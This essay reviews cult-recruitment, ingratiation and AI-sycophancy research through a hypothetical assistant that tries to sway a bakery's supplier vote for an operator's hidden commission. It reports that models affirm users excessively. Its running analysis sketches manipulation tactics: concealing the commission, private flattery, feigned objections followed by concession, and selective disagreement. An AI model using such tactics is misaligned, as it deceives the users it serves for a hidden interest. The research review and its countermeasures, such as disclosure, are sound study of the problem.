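In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, Guyana. The public wanted to know how anyone could have obeyed him, and brainwashing seemed to explain it.

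The idea came from research on "thought reform" in communist China. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton had studied 40 people who went through it, and Edgar Schein had studied 15 American civilians who had been prisoners there. Later theorists, most prominently the psychologist Margaret Singer, argued that a group could get similar results without imprisoning recruits, by manipulating them through affection and guilt. In *The Process of Brainwashing, Psychological Coercion, and Thought Reform*, Singer compares thought reform to a con game, in which social and psychological pressures work together to change a person's attitudes, quickly or slowly. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, sorts the pressures into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. On this view, love bombing works because friendliness makes recruits less wary.

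The evidence for the brainwashing theory was thin. Richardson points out that Lifton described only 11 of his subjects in detail, and that the Chinese methods mostly produced outward compliance, even in the short term. Lifton himself doubted that "brainwashing" was a useful term and disowned the use of his ideas in lawsuits against cults. Hassan's model had no quantitative test until his own doctoral thesis in 2020. According to Barker's 1986 review, supporters of the theory rarely studied current members and relied instead on former ones, particularly those who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired kidnappers held a member captive until the member renounced the faith. Deprogrammed people condemned their old movements far more than people who had left on their own did, perhaps because deprogramming involved accepting that they had been brainwashed.

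The American Psychological Association asked Singer and five colleagues to report on the question. In May 1987, a board of the association rejected their *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion and Control* because it found the work not rigorous enough. The board took no position on the theory of brainwashing itself, though people often cite the rejection as a ruling that brainwashing doesn't exist.

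The sociologists' work had weaknesses too. Several of them, including Barker, attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and their colleagues argued in print about whether they should. Barker's sharpest criticism of her own field was that few studies used control groups. She cites one study that gave nine reasons why young adults join cults, from idealism to dead-end jobs, and remarks that readers might wonder why all young adults had not joined. Richardson relies heavily on small memberships and high turnover, which are evidence against an irresistible technique but don't show how much a weaker technique influenced the people who stayed. Barker's London figures may also understate how effective the more systematic Californian workshops were.

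The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Singer's con game could succeed with a minority of people, and Barker never denied that the church put guests under pressure. She concluded that its techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". The sociologist Stephen Kent has suggested that brainwashing is better understood as a way of keeping members than of recruiting them, which would make the workshop the wrong place to look for it.

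Deception may also explain some of the recruitment that both sides attributed to affection or free choice. Galanter estimated from conversations with members that deception had brought in about half of the American recruits of the early 1970s. A guest who doesn't know which church is hosting the dinner can't weigh the hosts' friendliness against the church's reputation.

### What depended on the group

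Much of the pressure came from how groups placed people around the guest. At the workshop Galanter observed, the organisers balanced members and guests in each small discussion group so that leaders kept control, and they discouraged talk that strayed from the theme. In the group Lofland and Stark studied, a convert who wavered always had firm believers nearby to help them through the "attack of Satan".

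An AI system could imitate some of this. In the bakery's chat, an operator could give each of the four members a separate assistant that answers at any hour, remembers what they care about and responds to every doubt within seconds. Several agents could praise the same remark or favour the same supplier, although people may give less weight to agreement among agents than among friends. An operator who controlled the chat could also steer it away from awkward topics, as the workshop leaders did.

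Other parts are much harder to copy. The agents can't share a house with Daniel, cook for him or keep him up late. The recruiters gave up their weekends, and often their careers, so a guest had some reason to see their devotion as a sign of belief. An assistant gives up almost nothing to give Daniel its attention, and he probably knows that.

Most of Lofland and Stark's converts had nobody close enough to notice that they were changing, and the workshops took guests away from anyone who might have objected. The largest difference is that an AI system has no comparable power to remove people from someone's life, though a user may already be isolated. Priya, Daniel, Ruth and Owen go home every evening to people who have never spoken to the assistant, and they can talk to one another in the warehouse without it.

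## What does research on flattery and selling show?

Researchers have run many randomised experiments on flattery milder than love bombing. The requests they study, such as a favour or a small purchase, are closer in size to a vote on packaging. Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton note that ingratiation has generated more research than any other tactic people use to manage the impression they make.

### The flatterer's dilemma

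The social psychologist Edward Jones set out the main ideas in *Ingratiation* (1964), which describes how people make themselves liked by praising someone, agreeing with their opinions, doing them favours or presenting themselves well. He called the agreement "opinion conformity", and the bakery's assistant practises it when it tells both Priya and Daniel that they are right. A year earlier, Jones and two colleagues had paired junior naval cadets with senior ones and had them exchange written opinions. The juniors conformed more than the seniors, particularly on naval questions, where rank mattered most.

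Jones also described a dilemma. The more someone needs another person's goodwill, the more reason they have to flatter, but the other person can usually see that reason. For example, an employee who praises the boss the day before a pay review is hard to believe because they have a lot to gain.

Hilda Dickoff, who worked with Jones, tested this in 1961 by having an evaluator assess women students. The students liked the evaluator better when she praised them. But when she praised them, they liked her much less if they knew she wanted them to volunteer for her own experiment. Jones thought a skilled ingratiator would avoid suspicion by occasionally disagreeing about unimportant things.

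### Liking rises more than reward

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a guide for people who want to earn more so that they can give more away, lists Gordon's results by tactic. The results come from 69 studies and are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table converts each figure into a probability, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no effect.

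| Tactic | Effect (d) | Chance of a better rating than someone who did not use the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 | 59% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 0.23 | 56% |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 | 54% |
| A mixture of tactics | 0.10 | 53% |
| Doing favours | 0.05 | 51% |

Agreement helps, but not by much. Self-presentation tactics vary more than their average suggests, from 0.77 for modesty and 0.59 for apologising for poor performance to −0.17 for self-promotion. If these figures carry over to machines, an assistant may gain more by apologising for a wrong delivery date than by complimenting Owen's agenda.

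The effects were much larger in the laboratory than in the field, where the average was negative. Flattery may have done worse in the field because people there could see through it, which is presumably easier for colleagues who know each other's habits. In the discussion below the guide, a reader of Gordon's tables points out that the setting no longer predicted the effect once Gordon controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was. This seems to count against another possible explanation, that flattery works on strangers but becomes less effective among people who deal with each other every day.

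The same guide reports a second meta-analysis, by Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003), which covered 23 studies of influence tactics and career success. Ingratiation correlated with success at 0.23, and making a reasoned case with data correlated at 0.26. The other tactics, including assertiveness, self-promotion and offering favours in exchange, correlated with success at close to zero. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in success between people. Success could also cause some of the ingratiation, since employees whose careers are going well have more reason to be pleasant to the boss.

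Neither meta-analysis shows whether liking somebody makes people do what that person asks. Baron (1971) tested this with 60 women students in *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction*. Each student was told that a stranger had either agreed with her on all 12 items of an attitude questionnaire and rated her very favourably, or disagreed on all 12 and rated her very unfavourably. While the experimenter was out of the room, the stranger, who did not know which version the student had received, asked her for a favour.

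The smallest favour was to take a notebook to somebody in the student's dormitory. A larger one was to carry several heavy books back to the library, and the largest was to return the books, borrow them again in her own name and keep them for a few days. Significantly more students complied with the stranger they liked, but only when the request was relatively large, perhaps because most people will do a small favour for anyone.

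This is direct evidence that agreement and praise can lead to action, but each combination of stranger and request had only ten students. Baron also didn't include a neutral stranger, so students' refusal to help somebody who had insulted them could explain the whole difference. The contrast would be much smaller for the bakery's members, who would be choosing between an assistant that flatters them and one that is merely polite.

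### Compliments that people see through

In 2010, the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive. They gave participants a department store's leaflet that complimented readers on their fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell clothes. Some had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had no time limit. The researchers' Hong Kong university, HKUST (2010), reports that the hurried group rated the store as far more sincere.

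In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that flattery quickly makes people feel good, that they then correct for this feeling because they see the motive, and that the correction fades sooner than the feeling.

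If that is right, a compliment the assistant gave Priya two weeks ago could help it more than one given on the morning of the vote. But choosing a coupon costs nothing, and the participants knew very little else about the stores. The bakery's members have four bids to compare, so a faint good feeling should affect their decision less.

When participants read that the store was expensive and had a narrow range, their considered opinion of it fell, but their hurried opinion did not. Hurried opinions also predicted whether people said they would shop there better than considered ones did. People who already feel good about themselves seem to need the compliment less. Participants who first wrote about a quality they valued in themselves were less susceptible to the flattery, while those who wrote about something they wanted to change were more susceptible.

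Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) studied when shoppers notice a salesperson's motives. They argued that thinking about those motives takes attention, which a shopper may not have to spare during a conversation. When the motive was obvious, for example because the compliment came before the sale, both busy shoppers and onlookers held it against the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy shoppers judged the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did. In the bakery, Daniel might take a compliment at face value while loading a van, and Ruth might find it odd when she reads the chat that evening.

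People can also distrust flattery when the flatterer has nothing left to sell them. Kelley Main and colleagues (2007) found that shoppers trusted a flattering salesperson less even if the compliment came after the purchase.

### Copying people's words and gestures

Copying how someone talks or moves is a less obvious way to signal agreement. In the first of two experiments by Rick van Baaren and colleagues (2003), a waitress in a Dutch restaurant received tips about 70% larger when she repeated customers' orders word for word. Repeating an order also shows that she heard it correctly, so customers may have been rewarding accuracy as well as similarity.

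William Maddux and colleagues (2008) told some business students to copy their partner's mannerisms while negotiating the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so the pairs could agree only by adding other terms. About two-thirds of the pairs with a mimic reached a deal, compared with one in eight of the others, but these figures come from only about 30 pairs.

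Later tests with computer-generated characters have had mixed results. Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee (2005) had a virtual character argue for a campus security rule while repeating the listener's head movements four seconds later. It was more persuasive than a character that replayed somebody else's movements, and people rarely noticed the copying. Joanne Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) ran two studies of similar mimicry in virtual reality. In the first, which had 50 participants, people felt more rapport with characters that copied them but did not trust them more. In the second, which had 40 participants and a plan registered in advance, mimicry affected neither. Hale and Hamilton's studies were small, so they don't rule out a modest effect, but the research on mimicry is weak support for the claim that people are easier to influence when a character seems similar to them.

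### What onlookers make of it

Most people who read a compliment in a shared chat are not its target. Roos Vonk (1998) found that when people read about an employee who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates, they judged him slimy and strongly disliked him, a reaction Vonk named the "slime effect". Vonk (2002) found that people who receive flattery judge the flatterer more kindly than observers do, apparently because they would like the compliment to be true. An assistant would escape the slime effect in its original form if it were pleasant to everybody, but not if it praised Owen because he chairs the meeting and ignored Ruth's questions.

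Even a compliment that seems sincere can irritate a bystander. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that onlookers spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised. In *Flattery will get you everything*, they describe an experiment in which 209 female students imagined overhearing a shop assistant flatter another customer. The students' hurried reaction was envy, frustration and dislike of both the shop assistant and the customer, but those who had time to think judged both people favourably because the compliment seemed sincere.

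The hurried reaction was stronger when the other customer resembled the onlooker, according to HKUST (2016). But envy could also help the shop by making onlookers more willing to buy stylish, expensive jeans over a plainer, cheaper pair, especially if some time passed between the compliment and the choice. The researchers think the purchase restored their view of themselves as fashionable. A supplier contract offers little of that satisfaction, so resentment would probably matter more in the bakery. If the assistant keeps telling Daniel how perceptive he is, Ruth may start to dislike the assistant and, to a lesser extent, Daniel.

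Flattery can also change what onlookers think of the person who receives it. In a study described by its researchers in Fortune (2016), people in the role of new employees saw a colleague flatter a supervisor. If the supervisor responded warmly, the flattery had almost no effect on their impressions of the supervisor, because they could judge the supervisor's behaviour directly. So when the assistant praises Daniel, it is more likely to raise his standing with a new hire than with Ruth, who has worked with him for years. Flattery can also lower a person's standing, since observers tend to think a leader naive if he seems to believe it.

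Praising the whole group avoids some of these problems. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had 63 Italian university students read a speech by an invented candidate for a student post. Some versions included one sentence saying he had always valued the students of the department he was addressing. Students from that department rated him higher than students whose version left the sentence out. Students who read praise for a different department gave ratings in between, which did not differ significantly from those of either group.

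In Cavazza and Guidetti's second study, a candidate for political office addressed either students or farmers. When he flattered his audience, both its members and outsiders rated him more highly, and suspicion of his motives did not explain the result. The researchers suggest that outsiders take a speaker's kind words about others as a sign that the speaker is kind. Earlier experiments by Cavazza fit this explanation, because candidates who complimented a rival seemed more trustworthy, though no more competent, and gained support as a result.

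A remark such as "this committee asks better questions than most" would therefore probably be safer for the assistant than praising Daniel alone, since it leaves nobody out. The assistant might even benefit from praising the old supplier. But the participants read about imagined candidates, and only once. A group that hears the same praise every day for two weeks might like it less.

### Flattery and board seats

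Some of the best evidence about the rewards of ingratiation outside the laboratory comes from large American companies. James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed managers and directors about how often they complimented the chief executive, agreed with the chief executive's opinions or did personal favours. *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006) reported that managers who did this more were more likely to get seats on other boards to which their chief executive had ties. Ingratiation partly made up for lacking an elite education or social background. A 2007 follow-up reported that directors who ingratiated themselves also gained more board seats, but that women and members of ethnic minorities benefited less from the same behaviour.

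These are correlations, and managers who flatter may also be more ambitious or better at making contacts. The benefit was also to the flatterer's career, and helping an ally onto a board is different from changing one's mind about a supplier.

A later study by Sun Hyun Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) bears more directly on decisions. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgment and were less likely to change course when their company performed badly. Agreement seems to have made them hold on to their existing views. That would help an assistant if Priya already favoured Halden, but it could backfire if she favoured the old supplier.

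Stern and Westphal (2010) also asked how executives flatter without seeming to. Some framed a compliment as a request for advice, asking how the other person had carried out a strategy so well. Others argued for a while before giving in, or praised someone to a mutual friend who would pass it on. Managers who used such methods were more likely to win board appointments. The pretended argument refines Jones's advice to disagree about small things. An assistant could do the same by raising two objections to Daniel's plan and then letting him persuade it.

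### Computers that flatter

In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. They had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. One group received praise that they believed reflected their work. A second group received the same kind of praise after learning that it had nothing to do with how well they did, and a third received neutral messages.

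People who knew the computer's praise was meaningless were still in a better mood than the neutral group, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. They reacted much like people who thought the praise was sincere. Some of the effect of flattery therefore seems not to depend on believing that it is sincere.

Daniel Johnson and colleagues tested the idea again in 2004 and found the same pattern only among people with a lot of computer experience. Still, Du and colleagues cite the research on flattering computers as evidence that people may accept an AI system's praise much as they accept a person's. Fogg and Nass measured players' mood and opinions of the computer, but did not test whether the flattered players would then let it choose a supplier for them.

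### When flattery pays

These studies suggest that flattery works best in private, from someone with no visible motive. AI assistants usually talk to people in private. In a group, an assistant could compliment individual members only in private messages and praise only the group as a whole in the shared chat.

The motive is also easier to hide than it was for Jones's employee. People expect a subordinate to want a pay rise, but the bakery's staff may assume that software wants nothing. If the operator conceals the commission from Halden, the staff may not realise how much the assistant has to gain from the vote.

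Relative status is harder to apply to a machine. According to the guide to Gordon's results, flattery was the most effective tactic whether people aimed it at superiors, equals or subordinates, and its lead over other tactics was largest with superiors. Among equals, agreeing with opinions was nearly as effective. But ingratiation in general works more reliably when it comes from an equal or a superior, probably because a subordinate's motives are easier to guess. An AI system has no fixed rank, as Du and colleagues note, and users may treat it as an assistant, then as an expert or a confidant. Daniel would presumably value its approval of his plan more when he sees it as an expert on logistics than when he sees it as a tool for taking minutes.

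Telling the four members about the commission would probably weaken the flattery, because they would know the motive behind it, as Dickoff's students did. One announcement at the start might not be enough, since in Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment people's correction for an obvious motive had largely worn off after three days. Owen would do better to remind everyone of the commission just before they vote on Friday.

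## Do people trust AI assistants more when the assistants agree with them?

AI assistants affirm people much more readily than other people do. The Decoder gives the example of someone who asked whether it was acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

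### How often assistants affirm

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. They counted how often a reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human answers affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They affirmed 47% of the harmful acts in a set of 6,560 descriptions, which included faking a supervisor's signature.

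The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This figure appears to be the average of those three numbers, in percentage points. If so, it understates the difference on ordinary advice, where the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

Models newer than GPT-4o behave similarly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. On three sets of two-option questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They also gave the model opposing accounts of 1,591 Reddit disputes. In 25% of the disputes, it told both parties that they were not in the wrong, much as the bakery's assistant does with Priya and Daniel. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement reduced this only to 19%.

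An assistant may affirm people often without using affirmation to persuade them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and an AI playing the user, then had another model identify which of 40 persuasive techniques each reply used. Nearly every reply used at least one, even when nobody had asked the model to persuade, but the list is so broad that giving a reason counts as a technique. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of replies and encouragement in 20%. In conversations about mental health, encouragement rose to 53%, and affirmation and compliments also became more common.

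When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models used even more logic and selective framing, and almost stopped inviting the user to reflect. So these models seem to persuade mainly through argument. They also gave compliments about as often as human commenters on the same topics. But Alibaba's Qwen3 used affirmation 7 points more often than the average, so a reseller who wanted a friendly assistant could partly achieve that just by choosing the right model.

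### Affirmation compared with disapproval

Liking an assistant, thinking it competent and relying on it are different reactions. Someone can enjoy talking to an assistant without thinking it knows much, or return to it because it is convenient. Cheng and colleagues measured several of these reactions in three experiments with 2,405 American adults.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and the chatbot either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the effect of affirmation on participants' ratings, measured on seven-point scales.

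| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

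Affirmation raised participants' trust in the assistant's capability and integrity by similar, fairly modest amounts, and had a larger effect on their intention to return to it. The largest effects were on what participants thought of their own behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. But the affirming replies argued directly for the participant's side, so these effects are evidence about the content of the advice, not about whether an assistant can earn trust first and use it later.

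The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in trust may come from people trusting an adviser less because it criticised them. Baron's study of favours had the same problem. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral baseline was hard to create because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

The experiment with labels shows that people can trust a reply less and still be influenced by it just as much. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its integrity 1.09 points higher than those who believed an AI had, a bigger difference than affirmation made. But affirmation changed participants' views of the dispute equally under either label. Telling the bakery's staff that they are talking to software might therefore lower their trust in it without making its endorsements any less effective.

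### Affirmation compared with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. Because models lean towards agreement by default, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may also have removed some warmth. In one of their five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. They rated the affirming one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

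The largest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it 12 times about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the affirming version felt more understood than people with the neutral one, and the difference grew over time even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice, but they were no more certain of their own views.

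By the end, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, a small effect (d = 0.19). They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70. But they spent no less time with other people, so over three weeks, at least, the chatbot's agreement did not seem to isolate them as a residential workshop could.

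In another of the studies, 500 people tried unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with. The affirming version was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective.

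These results suggest that affirmation makes people like an assistant more and somewhat more inclined to rely on it, but doesn't make its advice seem better informed. Cheng and colleagues did find that people trusted an affirming assistant's capability more, but they compared it with one that had just told people they were wrong. The topics may matter too, since agreement about whether to end a friendship is little evidence of what an adviser knows.

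### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement separately from praise. They had 224 American adults discuss driverless cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes. Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview, then either moved to the participant's side or kept presenting both sides. Within each group, half of the chatbots complimented the participant and half kept a plain, professional tone.

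When the chatbots used a plain tone, participants found the agreeing one more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 versus 3.71 on a seven-point scale). When the chatbots also gave compliments, participants found the agreeing one less authentic (3.55 versus 4.03). Participants who rated their chatbot as more authentic also tended to trust it more. One man whose plain-spoken chatbot agreed with him didn't think it was programmed to agree, and thought he was making good points. Among those who got both agreement and compliments, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

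Sun concludes in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that people often recognise excessive flattery but find a chatbot's shifts of opinion much harder to detect when its tone stays neutral.

The evidence for this reversal is suggestive but not strong. The test for it gave p = 0.033, and the estimated effects on trust through authenticity were small. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the plain ones 4.81. Such a small difference seems unlikely to reliably turn agreement from an advantage into a drawback.

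However, Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their first experiment. Affirmation raised moral trust less when the assistant had a warm, human-like style, which reduced the gain by 0.57 points, or most of it. The style had no significant effect on trust in the assistant's capability or on people's intention to return. So people may doubt the sincerity of an assistant that is both warm and agreeable but still go back to it.

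Sun and Wang also found that agreement made people less irritated and defensive, which was linked to higher trust in the chatbot's competence but not to a stronger emotional bond. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a real presence, and this feeling was linked most closely to the emotional bond. This fits the idea that agreement and praise earn different kinds of goodwill. But participants rated their irritation, the chatbot's presence and their trust in the same questionnaire, so these analyses can't show which feeling caused which.

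Going by both experiments, the bakery's assistant would do better to tell Daniel only that the records support him, without also calling him perceptive. His colleagues would also find that response harder to object to.

Those colleagues are reading agreement aimed at somebody else, which seems to do little to increase their trust. Rehani et al. had two samples of nearly 300 people each read another person's conversation with a chatbot and rate it. Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust in the chatbot (−0.01 and 0.02). Signs of fawning, such as excessive flattery, correlated with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34), while enthusiasm correlated with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25). The chatbot's agreement with Daniel may therefore increase only his trust, and any fawning could make the other three trust it less. These are correlations, so readers who already distrusted a chatbot may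 have been quicker to see fawning in it.

### When users notice

In an experiment reported in *Flattering to Deceive*, agreement lowered trust. Participants had to use either a sycophantic version of ChatGPT or the standard one, and could then choose whether to continue with it. They could check its answers. Those with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they were less likely to continue using it. This is what one would expect from Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument about newspapers.

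Many users informally check whether an assistant is just agreeing with them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users noticed stock praise at the start of every answer. One who was using ChatGPT to plan a startup gave it deliberately weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival models, or noticed that it changed its position when they reworded a question. Ruth could run a similar test by proposing an obviously unsuitable supplier and seeing whether the assistant calls it a promising option.

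Some users who noticed this behaviour kept using the assistant but wrote instructions asking for criticism or learned to skip the compliments. Others switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user abandoned it after realising that the praise meant little. But other users welcomed the affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma or loneliness. By Noshin and colleagues' rough count of emotional words, favourable discussions were about as common as unfavourable ones, at 10% and 9.5%. The researchers had searched for posts about this kind of behaviour, so the figures don't show how many ordinary users notice it.

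### The cost of being accurate

People can also lose trust in an assistant that resists agreeing with them. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. After statistical adjustment, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.52 points lower than the default for trust, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.78 lower for respect, on five-point scales.

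The accuracy-first version was also the most reliable. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. The people discussing policy never saw those results, and their questions had no answer they could look up. That may be why the accuracy-first version's reliability didn't improve their opinion of it, whereas people who could check a sycophantic ChatGPT's answers trusted it less. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed. Isley and colleagues' rewritten replies suggest that a more receptive manner could recover some of the lost approval.

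The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on trust, satisfaction or respect. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. But if the result holds, an operator who makes an assistant more agreeable may gain almost no extra trust, because ordinary assistants already agree so much. The bakery's assistant could endorse everybody for two weeks and end up about as trusted as one without that instruction.

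### From liking to reliance

Most evidence that agreement increases reliance comes from what people say they intend to do, and the evidence from their behaviour is less clear. In the discussions Naveed and Fain studied, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version but exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others, between three and four per topic.

Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people write two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise their drafts. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the milder sycophantic version. People acted on feedback at least as much when it came from the less agreeable assistant, though they may have made more changes because that assistant found more to criticise. Their final emails were no better.

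Reliance can also mean returning to an assistant, and affirmation has a clearer effect on this, at least on whether people say they would return. Daniel might consult the bakery's assistant more often because it is pleasant to deal with, without thinking it knows any more about suppliers. It would then have more chances to mention Halden, but it would still have to convince him each time.

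## Does trust gained by agreement change minds or actions?

There is little evidence for the second link, from liking or trusting the bakery's assistant to voting for Halden. Within a single conversation, agreement seems to do little to change people's minds, while relevant facts do much more. Rapport may do more to get people to act than to change their minds, but the evidence for this comes from small or indirect studies.

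### Agreement within a conversation

Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. A control group then recorded their own views aloud, while everyone else talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to take one of the two positions or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite one.

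A different model then read the transcripts and judged whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic, either by endorsing the person's opinion or by softening its disagreement so much that it no longer challenged that opinion. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on how people's opinions changed. But after sycophantic conversations, people felt that the model was closer to their own views, and they rated those conversations as more pleasant and more persuasive. Feeling that a model is persuasive and shares one's views therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether one's opinion has changed.

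But sycophancy appeared in 98% of conversations when the model had no assigned position and about 87% when it had one, so at most about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of it. With so few for comparison, the margin of error on sycophancy's effect was about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the model's whole effect when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Sycophancy could have doubled or eliminated that effect, and the analysis might not have detected it.

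The analysis also seems to have measured movement along the scale rather than movement towards the model's position. If sycophancy helped the model push some people up the scale and others down, the two effects would partly cancel out. Because sycophancy was not randomly assigned, GPT-4o may also have flattered the people who were easiest to agree with.

### A sycophantic adviser that narrowed disagreement

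*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* avoids the last problem by assigning the amount of agreement at random. In the study, 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some savings, or how much tax somebody owed. They read about each decision and said which way they leaned. Then they either decided at once, discussed it for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or discussed it with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

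The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, 82% predicted that people with opposite leanings would end up further apart.

The two camps instead ended up closer together. Without a chat, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and each camp moved about the same distance towards the other. People also made smaller errors on questions with a right answer.

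The more sycophantic version gave 77% of its arguments to the person's side and left the gap almost unchanged. So agreement influenced people by keeping them where they had started. If Priya leans against Halden, endorsing her doubts will probably make her harder to move, much as flattery made chief executives less willing to abandon a failing strategy. An assistant trying to change her mind would have to agree with her about other things and disagree only about Halden. The experiment didn't test this, because the chatbots had no recommendation of their own to promote.

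The extra agreement didn't make people like the chatbot more either. They found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they fit Naveed and Fain's finding that making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable gains it little.

### Does agreement help criticism go down?

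A defender of the strategy could reply that agreement is meant to make people receptive to something unwelcome, not to persuade them by itself. The researchers also tested this idea, invoking the old line that "a spoonful of sugar helps the medicine go down". If the saying holds for chatbots, an argument against someone's leaning should move them more when the chatbot has also offered many arguments for it.

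They found no sign that extra supporting arguments made opposing arguments or objective facts more effective.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that softening people up works within a conversation, but the test was rough. The "sugar" consisted of supporting arguments, so the result is weak evidence about compliments or warmth. The result is also correlational, because the number of arguments varied with what each person wrote. Finally, influence through agreement depends on the agreement coming first, but the analysis counted arguments over the whole chat and didn't separate reassurance given before the criticism from reassurance given after it.

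### Users who discount flattery

The chatbot brought people's views closer together even though it favored each user's side, which is surprising. If users took every argument at face value, a chatbot that gave 62% of its arguments to their side should have pushed them further toward it. The researchers suggest that users expect a chatbot to flatter them and correct for the flattery. They also looked for evidence that opposing arguments carry more weight because people haven't thought of them, but found none.

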